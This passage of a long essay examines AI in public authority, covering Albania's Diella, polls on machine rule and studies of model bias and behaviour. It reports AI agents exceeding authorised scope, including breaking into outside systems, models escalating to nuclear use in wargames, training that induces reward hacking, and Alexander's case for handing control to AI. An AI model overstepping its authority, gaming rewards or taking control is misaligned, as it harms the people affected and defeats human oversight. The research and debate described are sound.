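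## Real machines given public authority: Albania's Diella and others

On 11 September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a new cabinet that included Diella, an AI system depicted as a woman in folk costume. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025), Diella would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions a government uses to choose private firms for work such as building roads or supplying software. Rama promised that tenders would be "100% free of corruption".

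Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU wants it to deal with corruption first. Rama blames family ties. According to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026), he calls Albania a country of cousins, where everybody knows somebody, and argues that technology has no friends and accepts no coffees. His government's avatar made the usual case for machine rule from a screen in parliament, claiming to have no relatives to favour, no friends to give contracts to and no emotions to cloud its judgement.

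Diella began as a chatbot that helped citizens use the state's website, e-Albania. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and still runs it, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Diella has no building, staff or budget of its own.

### A minister that the law does not recognise

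Two presidential decrees of September 2025 made Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister and for how it functions. Two weeks after the announcement, Kayser-Bril concluded in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella was not really part of the government. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether that would be the programmer. By then Rama was describing Diella's role more modestly, saying that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to it, not final decisions.

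Thirty-nine members of parliament from the Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the decrees, arguing that the president had invented a ministerial post with no basis in the constitution. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the judges found that the decrees addressed one person, Rama, and set no general rule, so the court could not review them as it would a law. They also found that Diella is a platform without legal personality, that it cannot act independently, and that nobody has appointed it to the Council of Ministers.

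The court also set out principles for any use of AI by the state. A technological tool cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" a public power, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), translated here from Albanian. Responsibility always stays with the official or body to whom the law gives the power, and officials may not use the technology as an excuse. Institutions must also be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the decrees.

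The decrees therefore survived partly because the minister they mention is legally a piece of software. The ruling partly answers the opposition, since the competent official is responsible for a bad award. But ABC Color notes that the government never named a person to answer for Diella's decisions. In a large tender, one official may write the requirements, another set the maximum price and a third compare the bids, all with the software's help. Unless the law specifies who is responsible for each step, each official can blame the others.

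### What Diella has decided

By November 2026, there was no sign that Diella had awarded any tenders. In September, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that Diella's role in procurement was still unclear. Reida Kashta, head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the network that the project was still in development and that her colleagues had only just finished writing the technical specifications. Late in the year, Rama said in a speech that the government was ready to begin building the new procurement system. The Albanian government's Media and Information Agency reproduced the speech in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

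Diella's planned role is more substantial than what it has done so far. It would draw on more than 40 public registers to fill a file about each firm, so firms would no longer have to collect certificates for each bid. It would also help write the requirements, calculate the maximum price and examine the offers. According to DESIblitz, it would make recommendations at four stages, with a human expert approving each one. Rama likewise says that humans will still make the decisions.

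Human approval can mean very little in practice. An official who approves 500 recommendations and rejects none may have checked them all and found them sound, or may have stopped reading them. The agency could find out by adding some files with known faults and counting how many the official catches. Without such a test, the agency can tell from the official's signature who is responsible for a decision, but not whether anyone checked it.

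Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told the news agency EFE that Diella was so far little more than a tool for promoting the government, a standard electronic service with a human face and a name. The evidence to date supports him. Diella is a poor test of machine rule because it has had no opportunity to govern.

### The case against the heads of AKSHI

Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime, known as SPAK, have accused the heads of AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, of rigging tenders. They had the director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, placed under house arrest. According to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*, both are suspected of belonging to a structured criminal group and of favouring certain companies through unlawful requirements. Prosecutors also allege that two businessmen,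 Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri, intimidated rival bidders into withdrawing their appeals. The authorities have seized assets worth about €40 million from several of the accused.

Prosecutors have yet to prove these accusations. On 12 October 2026, Karçanaj, by then no longer AKSHI's director, was still under investigation and had to report to the authorities, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. ABC Color reported in September that nothing suggested anyone had used Diella itself for wrongdoing.

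The case matters for Diella because the tenders were allegedly rigged through their requirements. Suppose five firms bid for a €10 million contract, and an official adds a requirement that the winner must have completed three similar projects for the same agency. Only one firm has done so. A machine that applies the requirement equally to all five will exclude the other four, and its decision will look less corrupt than an official's would have. Diella has no relatives to favour, but the people who write its requirements do, so Wiener's warning about owners applies here too. Jorida Tabaku, a Democratic Party member of parliament, fears that AI in a system without integrity will become a black box that centralises power instead of exposing abuse.

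A machine could still help if it wrote or checked the requirements as well. It could compare them with those in thousands of earlier tenders and flag any that only one firm could meet. But it would need independent access to the records, and someone outside the agency would have to see the warnings.

### A Japanese party and the British state

In the month Rama presented Diella, a small Japanese party called Path to Rebirth announced that an AI would lead it. Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor who came second in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, had founded the party in January 2025. He left after it failed to win a seat in that summer's elections. His successor, Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student who researches AI, said he would assist the AI. It would decide matters such as how to distribute the party's resources, and members would remain free in their political activities.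 Okumura had not decided which system the party would use or when it would start.

Okumura remained the party's formal head, so he would answer for the AI's decisions. Members who disliked the arrangement could leave, and voters could ignore the party, as nearly all of them had. This makes the experiment much safer than a machine government but also much less informative, because decisions about how to divide a small party's money bind almost nobody.

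British officials have put AI to a more consequential use with less publicity. Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup*, a *New Statesman* investigation, that text written by a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is now in an act of parliament. When the officials involved read in April 2025 that the United Arab Emirates planned to be the first country to write laws with AI, they were tempted to reply that Britain had already done so, but decided not to make it public. The government also used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in the June 2025 Spending Review, which helped determine what Britain would spend on schools, hospitals and housing.

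No machine has a title or a vote in this arrangement. Parliament passed the act and ministers agreed the spending plans, so they answer for the results. Dunn nevertheless describes control being quietly handed over through the advice and analysis behind decisions. His concern is reasonable, as it was with software that filters nuclear warnings for a president, but officials may have checked and rewritten everything important. A record of each draft and the changes people made to it would help show whether they did. Secrecy makes it hard for voters even to ask, whereas Albanians at least know that Diella exists.

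Dunn also stresses that the underlying models come from the United States and China. A government can dismiss an adviser it suspects of serving someone else's interests, but it would find it harder to detect a slight slant in software that thousands of civil servants use, and harder still to replace that software once their work depended on it.

### How impartial the models are

Researchers can test for such a slant by changing something that should not matter and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado gave 22 language models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. He covered 70 professions and swapped the names between the CVs so that differences in qualifications would cancel out. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of cases. They also chose the candidate listed first in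 the prompt in 63.5% of cases.

The preference for the first candidate may be the more worrying result for a tender. If a model with this preference compared every pair of bids in both orders, its choice would change in at least 27% of pairs. Such a model is not impartial, even though it has no stake in the outcome. An agency could address this fairly simply by running each comparison in both orders and sending the case to a person whenever the winner changed. The same check would not work on a human judge, who would remember the case. Rozado's study cannot show how Diella would behave, because a procurement system might use fixed scores instead of choosing between two documents.

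Political slant is harder to measure because people disagree about what a neutral answer is. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge how 24 models answered 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left, and Democrats often agreed with Republicans. Asking a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

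This study measures how politically slanted a model's answers seem to Americans, not whether the answers are correct or whether a model with left-leaning answers would award a road contract unfairly. It also shows that a short instruction can change a model's apparent politics. Successive governments could use such instructions to correct or introduce bias, so citizens would need to see them.

Models have done better when asked to apply the law. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that about thirty US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. That experiment varied whether a precedent favoured the defendant and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which had no legal relevance. The human judges responded to the sympathetic defendant and hardly at all to the precedent. GPT-4o did the reverse, and rewording its instructions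 did not make it behave more like the judges.

*Silicon Formalism*, a 2026 sequel, tested GPT-5 on a dispute about which state's law should govern a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the 61 federal judges who had faced the same problem did so about half the time.

These are impressive results for a machine arbiter, but the task was narrow. The experimenters supplied the facts and chose problems with an identifiable legal answer. A real judge also has to decide which witness is lying, and many disputes reach court because the law is unclear. Some of the human judges' disobedience may also be desirable, since a judge who bends a cruel law for a sympathetic defendant may do more good than a machine that applies it perfectly.

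### Nuclear crises and agents that exceed their orders

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested models in a role much closer to that of Colossus. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Over 21 games and a total of 329 turns, they chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type intended for the battlefield. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give in to its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing badly.

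Payne also found that threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. When both sides had a reputation for carrying out their threats, conflicts sped up. These findings are a problem for the theory of deterrence behind Klaatu's robots and Colossus, although that theory concerns a single power that nobody can resist, and Payne's players were roughly matched.

His simulations undermine the hope of the President in *Colossus* that a leader without fear or hate would also be cautious. The models had no cities to lose, and could at least have inferred that nobody would die. The simulations provide little evidence about impartiality, because each model was a party to the dispute and had been told to pursue its own country's interests. A model that escalates as a president might still be fair when mediating between two other parties. The simulations also don't show that models are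 more warlike than people, which would require a comparison with human players in the same crises.

An arbiter also has to stay within the matters people have given it. In 2026, agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) from several AI laboratories exceeded the scope their operators had authorised. Some broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, partly because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

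The Albanian court's principle that software cannot expand its own powers binds officials but does not restrain the software. A tender system would also need technical limits, such as permission to read company registers but not to alter them. The agents that failed in 2026 had powerful tools and difficult goals, so their failures do not show that every AI system will overstep. A program that can only read bids and print scores has few ways to exceed its orders, though the same limits would make it less useful.

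### What the machines would replace

Machines should be compared with the people who now make these decisions, and in Albania those people's record explains why Rama's promise had some appeal. Officials awarded a €128.2 million contract to build and run a waste incinerator for Tirana. Prosecutors say the project brought in about €107 million between 2017 and 2023, but only about €21 million went into construction, according to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Sends Tirana Incinerator Case to Trial* (2026). Courts had already convicted a former environment minister and other officials in related proceedings.

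Prosecutors have also charged Belinda Balluku, Rama's former deputy prime minister, over nine tenders. Some Albanian reports put the tenders' combined value at about €1.2 billion, according to Albeu's *SPAK closes investigation into Belinda Balluku, files five criminal charges!* (2026). In November 2026, SPAK sent the case against her and 27 others to court, according to Kosova.Today's *SPAK dërgon në gjykatë dosjen ndaj ish-zv kryeministres Balluku* (2026).

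Rama says Albanian procurement has improved. By his figures, officials awarded 31% of contracts without competition in 2012 and only 2.4% in the latest full year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian tenders attracted a single bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. As prime minister, Rama has an interest in reporting improvement, and bid counts cannot show whether rivals were frightened off or paid to lose. Any real improvement came from new laws and electronic publication, before Diella had any part in choosing winners.

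Human judges can be inconsistent even when they don't take bribes. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 imaginary offenders. The judges unanimously chose prison in only three cases. In one fraud case, the average proposed prison term was eight and a half years and the longest was life.

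*Refugee Roulette*, by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag (2007), found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants while another in the same building granted it to 88%. Using a single machine to decide every case would remove such differences between judges. But the machine might reject every deserving applicant with an unusual story, and there would be no second judge whose decisions could reveal the mistake.

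The best evidence that a machine can outperform judges comes from bail hearings, where judges decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on several hundred thousand New York cases to predict who would fail to appear in court. They estimated that it could cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed appearances.

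As with the Sibyl System, nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this by comparing strict and lenient judges who received similar cases. They had records of how people behaved after the lenient judges released them, and the program was better at choosing which of these people to jail next than the stricter judges appeared to be.

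The result comes from a simulation with past records, so no judge used the program. It also concerns a single prediction whose outcome a court can later check. The program could not determine how many people to jail to prevent one missed hearing, which is a different kind of question.

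## What the stories do to public opinion and to AI models

Edi Rama's promise for Diella appealed to people who trust a machine more than their politicians. Surveys in other countries suggest there are many such people, but the number depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question.

### What people say about machine government

A 2019 survey in eight countries found that one in four Europeans would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country, according to IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*. Diego Rubio, who directed the Spanish university's centre for the governance of change, told reporters that the result probably had to do with growing mistrust of politicians (quoted in TechCentral).

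The share seemed to double in two years. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States. It asked how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". In Europe, 51% were in favour. Support was highest in Spain, at 66%, while 69% of British respondents were against the idea. Three quarters of Chinese respondents liked it, and 60% of Americans did not. The sample averages about 250 people per country, so each national figure could easily be off by six points.

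The wording made the offer attractive by telling people that the algorithm would serve their interests, which is what a cautious voter would want to find out. The question also had no "don't know" option, although several others in the survey did. Many Europeans might have chosen it. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* describes a later survey in which between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or a "don't know" about AI's merits. The question proposed having fewer politicians, but the headline of IE University's press release, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, implied having none.

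Other answers from the same people suggest that support among the 51% was weak. Only about a third of the Europeans wanted AI rather than a civil servant to decide on their visa or welfare payments, even though they were told at the start of the question that AI is often more accurate than humans. It would be strange to trust an algorithm with the law but not with a visa. Some of the 51% may have been judging their politicians instead. When asked what would most improve their belief in democracy, both Europeans and Americans put ending corruption first.

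Two American polls from 2025 show a similar gap. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* surveyed 5,023 adults recruited by random sampling of home addresses. Most were happy for AI to help forecast the weather, but 60% opposed giving it a role in decisions about how to govern the country, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025).

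A few months later, a pollster asked 1,496 likely voters under 40 whether they would take power from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI control the majority of public policy. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) lists 41% in support and 49% opposed. Young people were also more supportive in the European survey, so age may explain part of the difference from Pew's figure. But this question began with a reminder that many Americans are unhappy with their officials, and respondents were told to suppose that AI keeps improving. In another question, 35% supported giving an AI control of all the world's largest militaries to reduce war deaths, which is roughly the job Colossus gave itself. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll, according to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, a headline that omits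 the larger share who were opposed.

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from a survey that asked the same people several versions of the question. The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public participation in decisions about AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, and 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% chose to have an AI decide for them. Another 8.4% chose to have a human decide for them, and about half wanted an AI to explain the issues while they decided themselves.

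Better machines would not persuade everyone either. Even if AI decides more accurately than people, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed that because humans are the ones affected, "we are the ones who make the decision ...". That objection would stand despite GPT-5's perfect score on a legal problem that half the judges failed. The organisation recruited its participants online and two thirds were under 35, so the figures don't represent the world's population. But the 36.6% and 3.7% come from the same group of people, so the skewed sample can't explain the difference between them.

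The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that in earlier surveys, 58% of people trusted AI chatbots more than elected representatives and 37% thought AI could make better decisions. The project's annual review, *Democracy and AI*, gives the second figure as 58%, probably by mistake. The review also found that 28% would let an AI override rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome, as VIKI does in the film *I, Robot*.

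### The poll about pets

Most of these questions don't describe what life under a machine would be like. In late 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research described it to just over 2,000 Americans, using futures that AI companies present as a success. In *Building an unpopular world*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions and 59% rejected a world run by superintelligent AI. One question compared people to well-cared-for pet dogs, blissful and free of material worries but with little role or control, which is the life Minsky had predicted for them if they were lucky. About two thirds turned this down, according to the blogger Koenfucius (2026) in *Rule by AI*.

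People dislike being compared to dogs, and more might have accepted the same life if the question had compared it to a long and comfortable retirement. But the word "dog" can't account for most of the refusals, since almost as many people rejected a world run by superintelligent AI. Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting AI "gone right", and the results support this for the futures in the poll. The answers are consistent with her explanation that people sense they would lose control over their lives, but don't establish it.

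Polls that ask about human control of AI find large majorities in favor of it. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Nova, Bulgarian broadcaster, *Според повечето американци изкуственият интелект се развива твърде бързо*, 2026). In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In June, 77% of registered voters said that people should always treat AI as a tool under human control (The Center Square, *Poll*, 2026). The alternative in that question was an AI with legal rights, so the question could not identify voters who wanted a machine to govern without such rights.

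Support is therefore highest when people compare a machine with politicians they distrust, and it falls sharply when they compare it with deciding for themselves. Neither IE University nor Rasmussen told people whether they could later take the power back. A voter might give an algorithm a few seats for one term but refuse to give it any permanently. A pollster could test this by asking half the sample about a temporary handover and the other half about a permanent one.

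### Whether fiction causes these opinions

People bring up films when they talk about AI. A truck driver in Minnesota, interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, mentioned *The Terminator* and said that people make the connection immediately. Mike Noble, whose firm ran the June survey, said that many people had watched a lot of science fiction. Neither comment shows that a film changed anybody's mind. The driver's greatest fear was losing his job to driverless trucks, and he could have had that fear without seeing any films.

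Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter's *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018) describes a survey experiment on American adults' views of "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. People who had seen a larger number of frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. The link was stronger among those who were asked about popular culture just before they were asked about the weapons.

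Only the second result comes from an experiment. The researchers chose who was reminded of films before answering, but they did not control which films people had watched over the years. Somebody who already worries about military robots may seek out films about them, or avoid them. The experiment shows that a reminder of fiction can increase its influence on people's answers, so a pollster who mentions *The Terminator* in one question should expect it to affect answers to the next. The paper's subtitle answers its question with "Yes and No".

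In *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Calvert Jones and Celia Paris assigned the fiction themselves. In their first experiment, they randomly split about 270 people into three groups. One read an extract from *The Hunger Games* and watched scenes from the film, another did the same with *Divergent*, and the third got no fiction. Both series are about young people who rebel against an oppressive government. People in the two fiction groups were about eight percentage points more likely than those given no fiction to say that violent protest or armed rebellion could be justified.

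Two more experiments addressed the objection that any violent film might do this. Scenes from the *Fast and Furious* series, which is violent but has no tyrant, did not have the effect, and neither did news footage of real protests. Jones and Paris had also expected dystopian stories to reduce trust in government, but found no evidence that they did. This counts against the popular theory that stories of wicked rulers lead people to prefer robot rule by teaching them to despise politicians.

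The experiments measured what people said soon after watching, and the eight-point effect may fade within a week. The tyrants in both series are also humans rather than machines. Fiction can also make people more comfortable with machines. In *Science Fiction Reduces the Eeriness of Android Robots* (2015), Martina Mara and Markus Appel had visitors meet a humanlike robot. Those who had first read a science fiction story about it found it less eerie than those who had read a factual leaflet or nothing.

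None of these studies tested a story in which a machine governs, so the claim that such stories make people fear or want machine rule, though plausible, is untested. Researchers could test it without much difficulty by giving one randomly assigned group "The Evitable Conflict", another "With Folded Hands" and a third a story with no robots, then asking all of them the question about parliamentary seats a month later.

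### Why the hopes and the fears resemble each other

A single story might not push opinion in one direction anyway. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge studied about 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a fear attached:

| The hope | The fear that goes with it |
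|---|---|
| Immortality: machines let people live much longer | Inhumanity: people stop being human in the process |
| Ease: machines do the work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more |
| Gratification: machines provide company and pleasure | Alienation: people lose interest in each other |
| Dominance: machines give their owners power over others | Uprising: the machines turn that power on their owners |

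The humanoids take Underhill from ease to obsolescence in a few days, and the President in *Colossus* goes from dominance to uprising even faster. Cave and Dihal think the balance between hope and fear depends on control. As long as people believe they are in charge of the machine, the future looks like the hopes in the left-hand column.

The pairs classify stories, and another reader might have sorted the 300 works differently. Relating them to public opinion takes separate evidence. In *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan presented all eight ideas to a representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain. Only two, AI making life easier and AI extending life, excited more people than they worried. The other two hopes, gratification and dominance, caused more concern than excitement, so people sometimes seem to see the fear even when a pollster presents only the hope. Many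 also felt they had no influence over how AI developed. A quarter thought that "AI" meant robots. Films may have contributed to that idea, but the survey couldn't show where it came from.

### Testing AI models on the stories

A large language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, including novels, film synopses and arguments about both. This has led to a worry that the stories could influence AI models, much like the worry about viewers. If a model is told that it is a computer in charge of missiles, the most likely continuation in its training data may be that it launches them. But the same data also contains thousands of reviews in which critics explain that the computer was wrong.

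In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) set out to measure which ethical decisions models favor. They had a language model list works in which a robot or an AI makes an ethical decision, and it produced 824 titles, including 95 non-fiction books. For each title, the model recalled the important moments, described the situation, and listed what the machine did along with better and worse alternatives. This gave 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers. People then marked answers to a small sample of the questions as acceptable or not, and the researchers kept only the 264 answers on which everyone agreed.

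In two of the questions, human judges favoured machines that give the decision back to people. One casts the model as Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator*, which is about to launch a nuclear strike because it considers its creators the greatest threat to stability. The judges rejected the launch and accepted answers in which the machine explains its worries to humanity or asks human experts to check its conclusions. In the other, a machine that makes paperclips could turn everybody into raw material, and the judges approved of it stopping to ask its creators for guidance.

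Judged this way, the machines in the stories acted acceptably only 21.2% of the time. Google's Gemini agreed with the human judges on 79.4% of answers. When given a "constitution", a list of rules drawn from the same fiction, it agreed on 95.8%. The researchers read this as a sign that current models, unlike fictional robots, are highly aligned with human values.

The improvement from 79.4% to 95.8% is the more reliable finding, because only the rules change while the model and the questions stay the same. The comparison with fiction is much weaker. Writers choose moments when something goes wrong because those make better stories, so the 21.2% figure reflects storytelling more than robots. The scores also measure different things. A fictional machine is scored on the one thing it did, while Gemini is scored on judging which of several written answers are acceptable, where random guessing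 would be right about half the time. Gemini's training data also presumably includes the plots of films such as *The Terminator*, so it may recognise the villain's choice without being any less likely to make a similar one in a situation that no film has covered.

The questions do not always match the works they came from. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a model's memory causes errors, such as the one in the Skynet question. In the question, Skynet attacks to preserve life on the planet, but in the film it attacks because it sees humans as a threat to itself. They argue that a dilemma can be useful even if it misstates its source, which is fair for a test of judgement. Still, the mistake turns a machine that defends itself into one that kills people for the general good, as VIKI does.

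Fiction also shaped the rules. One that the model drew from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) reads "I shall not initiate violent actions against humans unless in immediate self-defense." This permits violence in self-defense, which Asimov's Three Laws forbid. The researchers noticed that stories built on conflict tend to produce such rules, and added steps in which a model removes or amends bad ones. They intend the results for research, not for robots whose safety people depend on.

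### Changing the stories a model learns from

To find out whether hostile fiction makes a model worse, researchers have to change its training data and see whether its behaviour changes, because multiple-choice answers can't show this. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small models from scratch, with 6.9 billion adjustable parameters each, and varied how much text about AI behaviour the training data contained. Extra documents about AI systems behaving badly made the models choose bad actions more often in tests, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

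This is the best evidence so far that the text about AI in a model's training data affects how it behaves, because the models were otherwise the same. However, the researchers generated the extra documents by machine for the experiment and added far more of them than robot novels would supply, so the result doesn't show how much harm, if any, *Colossus* has done.

An earlier Anthropic experiment, *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), supports the same conclusion. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Training a model on documents that described Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as prone to reward hacking made the model more likely to do it, even though the documents contained no instructions to cheat. Further training removed the most serious misbehaviour.

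*Teaching Claude why* describes how Anthropic has also tried to use this effect for good, by training Claude partly on stories about AI systems that behave well. Anthropic hopes the model will learn the reasons for good conduct from characters who act on them, and apply those reasons in situations the stories don't cover. A list of forbidden acts can't teach this, and neither could the single sentence Sledge gave his robots.

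Even if good stories improved a model's behavior, that would not prove that bad ones had harmed it, because good stories could also improve a model that had never been trained on bad ones. To show that hostile fiction does harm, researchers would have to remove it from the training data and find that the model behaved better. They would also have to check that the model hadn't lost its knowledge of what can go wrong. A model trained without stories about the humanoids, for example, may be slower to recognize the problem with an order to keep everyone safe.

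### What a model ought to say about taking control

Developers also influence what a model says about machine rule by publishing rules for its behaviour and training it to follow them. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, for instance, includes principles that favour responses that show less desire for power or pose less long-term risk to humanity. By those standards, a model asked whether AI should take control of human affairs ought to say no, or at least show no desire for control.

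In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked how well models keep to such rules. They split the published rules of three developers into 118 statements and had a model write 20 test questions for each. They then put the questions to 16 models from six developers and had other models judge the answers. Their minimum standard was that a company's model should satisfy the company's own rules, as judged by the company's own model. The pass rate was 81.6% for Anthropic, 75.9% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Google's rules came from an experimental chatbot of 2022, so the ranking is a poor guide to current products.

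A low score may be the fault of the rule or the judge rather than the model. One of OpenAI's rules told a model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to stick to generic advice and admit its lack of expertise. When models explained how to give CPR, the judges marked them down, although CPR might have saved a life. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges followed the rule's narrow wording and missed its spirit, which is the same mistake Wiener's monkey's paw made.

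A model's correct answer to a question about taking control is also weak evidence of what it would do with control. The agents that exceeded their operators' authority in 2026 did so while carrying out tasks, not while answering questions about machine government. A model trained to disclaim power will disclaim it whether or not it would use power well, just as Clay Forester praises the humanoids after they have altered his mind. To learn more, testers have to give a model some authority and a chance to take more, then watch what it does.

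## The 2026 dispute over handing control to AI

In the autumn of 2026, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published an essay called "Against Against Handover" on Astral Codex Ten, his blog, which has many readers in the AI industry. He argued that people might do well to give power to a machine that shows little desire for it, a trait Anthropic wants Claude to have. The argument that followed drew in senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and a governor who may run for president.

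### Succession and handover

Alexander was answering critics who had accused people in AI safety, including him, of successionism. He uses the word for the view that AI systems should take over the Earth even if they kill people or trample on their interests, and he says AI safety opposes exactly that. Supporters of handover put human interests first. They think AI systems in positions of control might serve those interests well if the systems are aligned, meaning that they pursue the aims people intend. Alexander finds this plausible. He complains that critics lump the two views together, though he thanks commenters who pointed out that the essays he links to do separate them.

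Some people hold the first view. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) cites an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that calls humanity a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. Teslo doesn't think this view is common, even in San Francisco.

Successionists and people who support a handover for humanity's sake could recommend the same arrangement and still disagree about what would count as failure. If the machines began to neglect people, the second group would want to end the handover, while successionists might not mind. That disagreement would have practical effects only while people could still end the handover. If it were permanent, whether it served people would depend only on the machines' own aims.

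Alexander thinks handover sounds strange mainly to people who see the state as the highest expression of a nation and want one of their own at the top. He says liberals see it as a service that provides order, coordination and redistribution. If robots collect rubbish more safely than people do, towns will use robots, and a president is supposed to be a public servant too. The comparison works for services whose customers agree on the result. Everyone wants the bins emptied, but a legislature exists largely because people disagree about what they want. A machine could calculate how many bin collections a town would lose by building a new school, but somebody would still have to decide which matters more.

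### When soldiers and workers are machines

Alexander mainly argues that leaving humans in charge is dangerous. An elected government, unlike the Culture's Minds, depends on its workers and soldiers, and he thinks their belief in democracy restrains officials who would like to be tyrants. Once AI can replace those workers and soldiers, a president or a handful of officials could seize power, and nobody would be in a position to refuse. With advanced enough technology, they might control everyone else's minds forever.

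Alexander looks for ways to keep people in command and finds them all weak. Giving every citizen an equal share of the economy's AI would not help, because an army has to take orders from someone. If it obeys the president, the president can stage a coup. If orders also need the approval of the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, those officials can stage one together. A majority of voters could in theory approve each military order with private digital keys, but he doubts that any country would set this up. Defenders of freedom would also have to defeat every attempt at dictatorship, because a single success would be enough to establish one.

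As an illustration with invented figures, suppose each four-year presidential term carries a 2% chance that someone will use an AI army to take permanent power. Over a century, or 25 terms, the chance reaches about 40%. If handing control to AI carries a one-time 5% chance of putting a bad machine in charge for good, human rule becomes the riskier choice by the end of the third term.

The same figures can justify waiting. If four more years of testing halved the risk of a bad machine to 2.5%, waiting one term before handing over control would bring the total risk to about 4.5%, which is better than handing it over at once. Waiting a second term to halve the machine's risk again would bring the total to about 5.2%, so one term would be the right delay. This assumes that the machine's risk comes only once, but a government that runs on software will have to update it, and any update could introduce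 a new fault.

Alexander may also overstate how quickly a democracy would fall without its old checks. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' work and taxes, and many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Norway still has human soldiers, so its example shows only that a country can lose part of one check and keep its institutions.

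### From loyal soldiers to "God"

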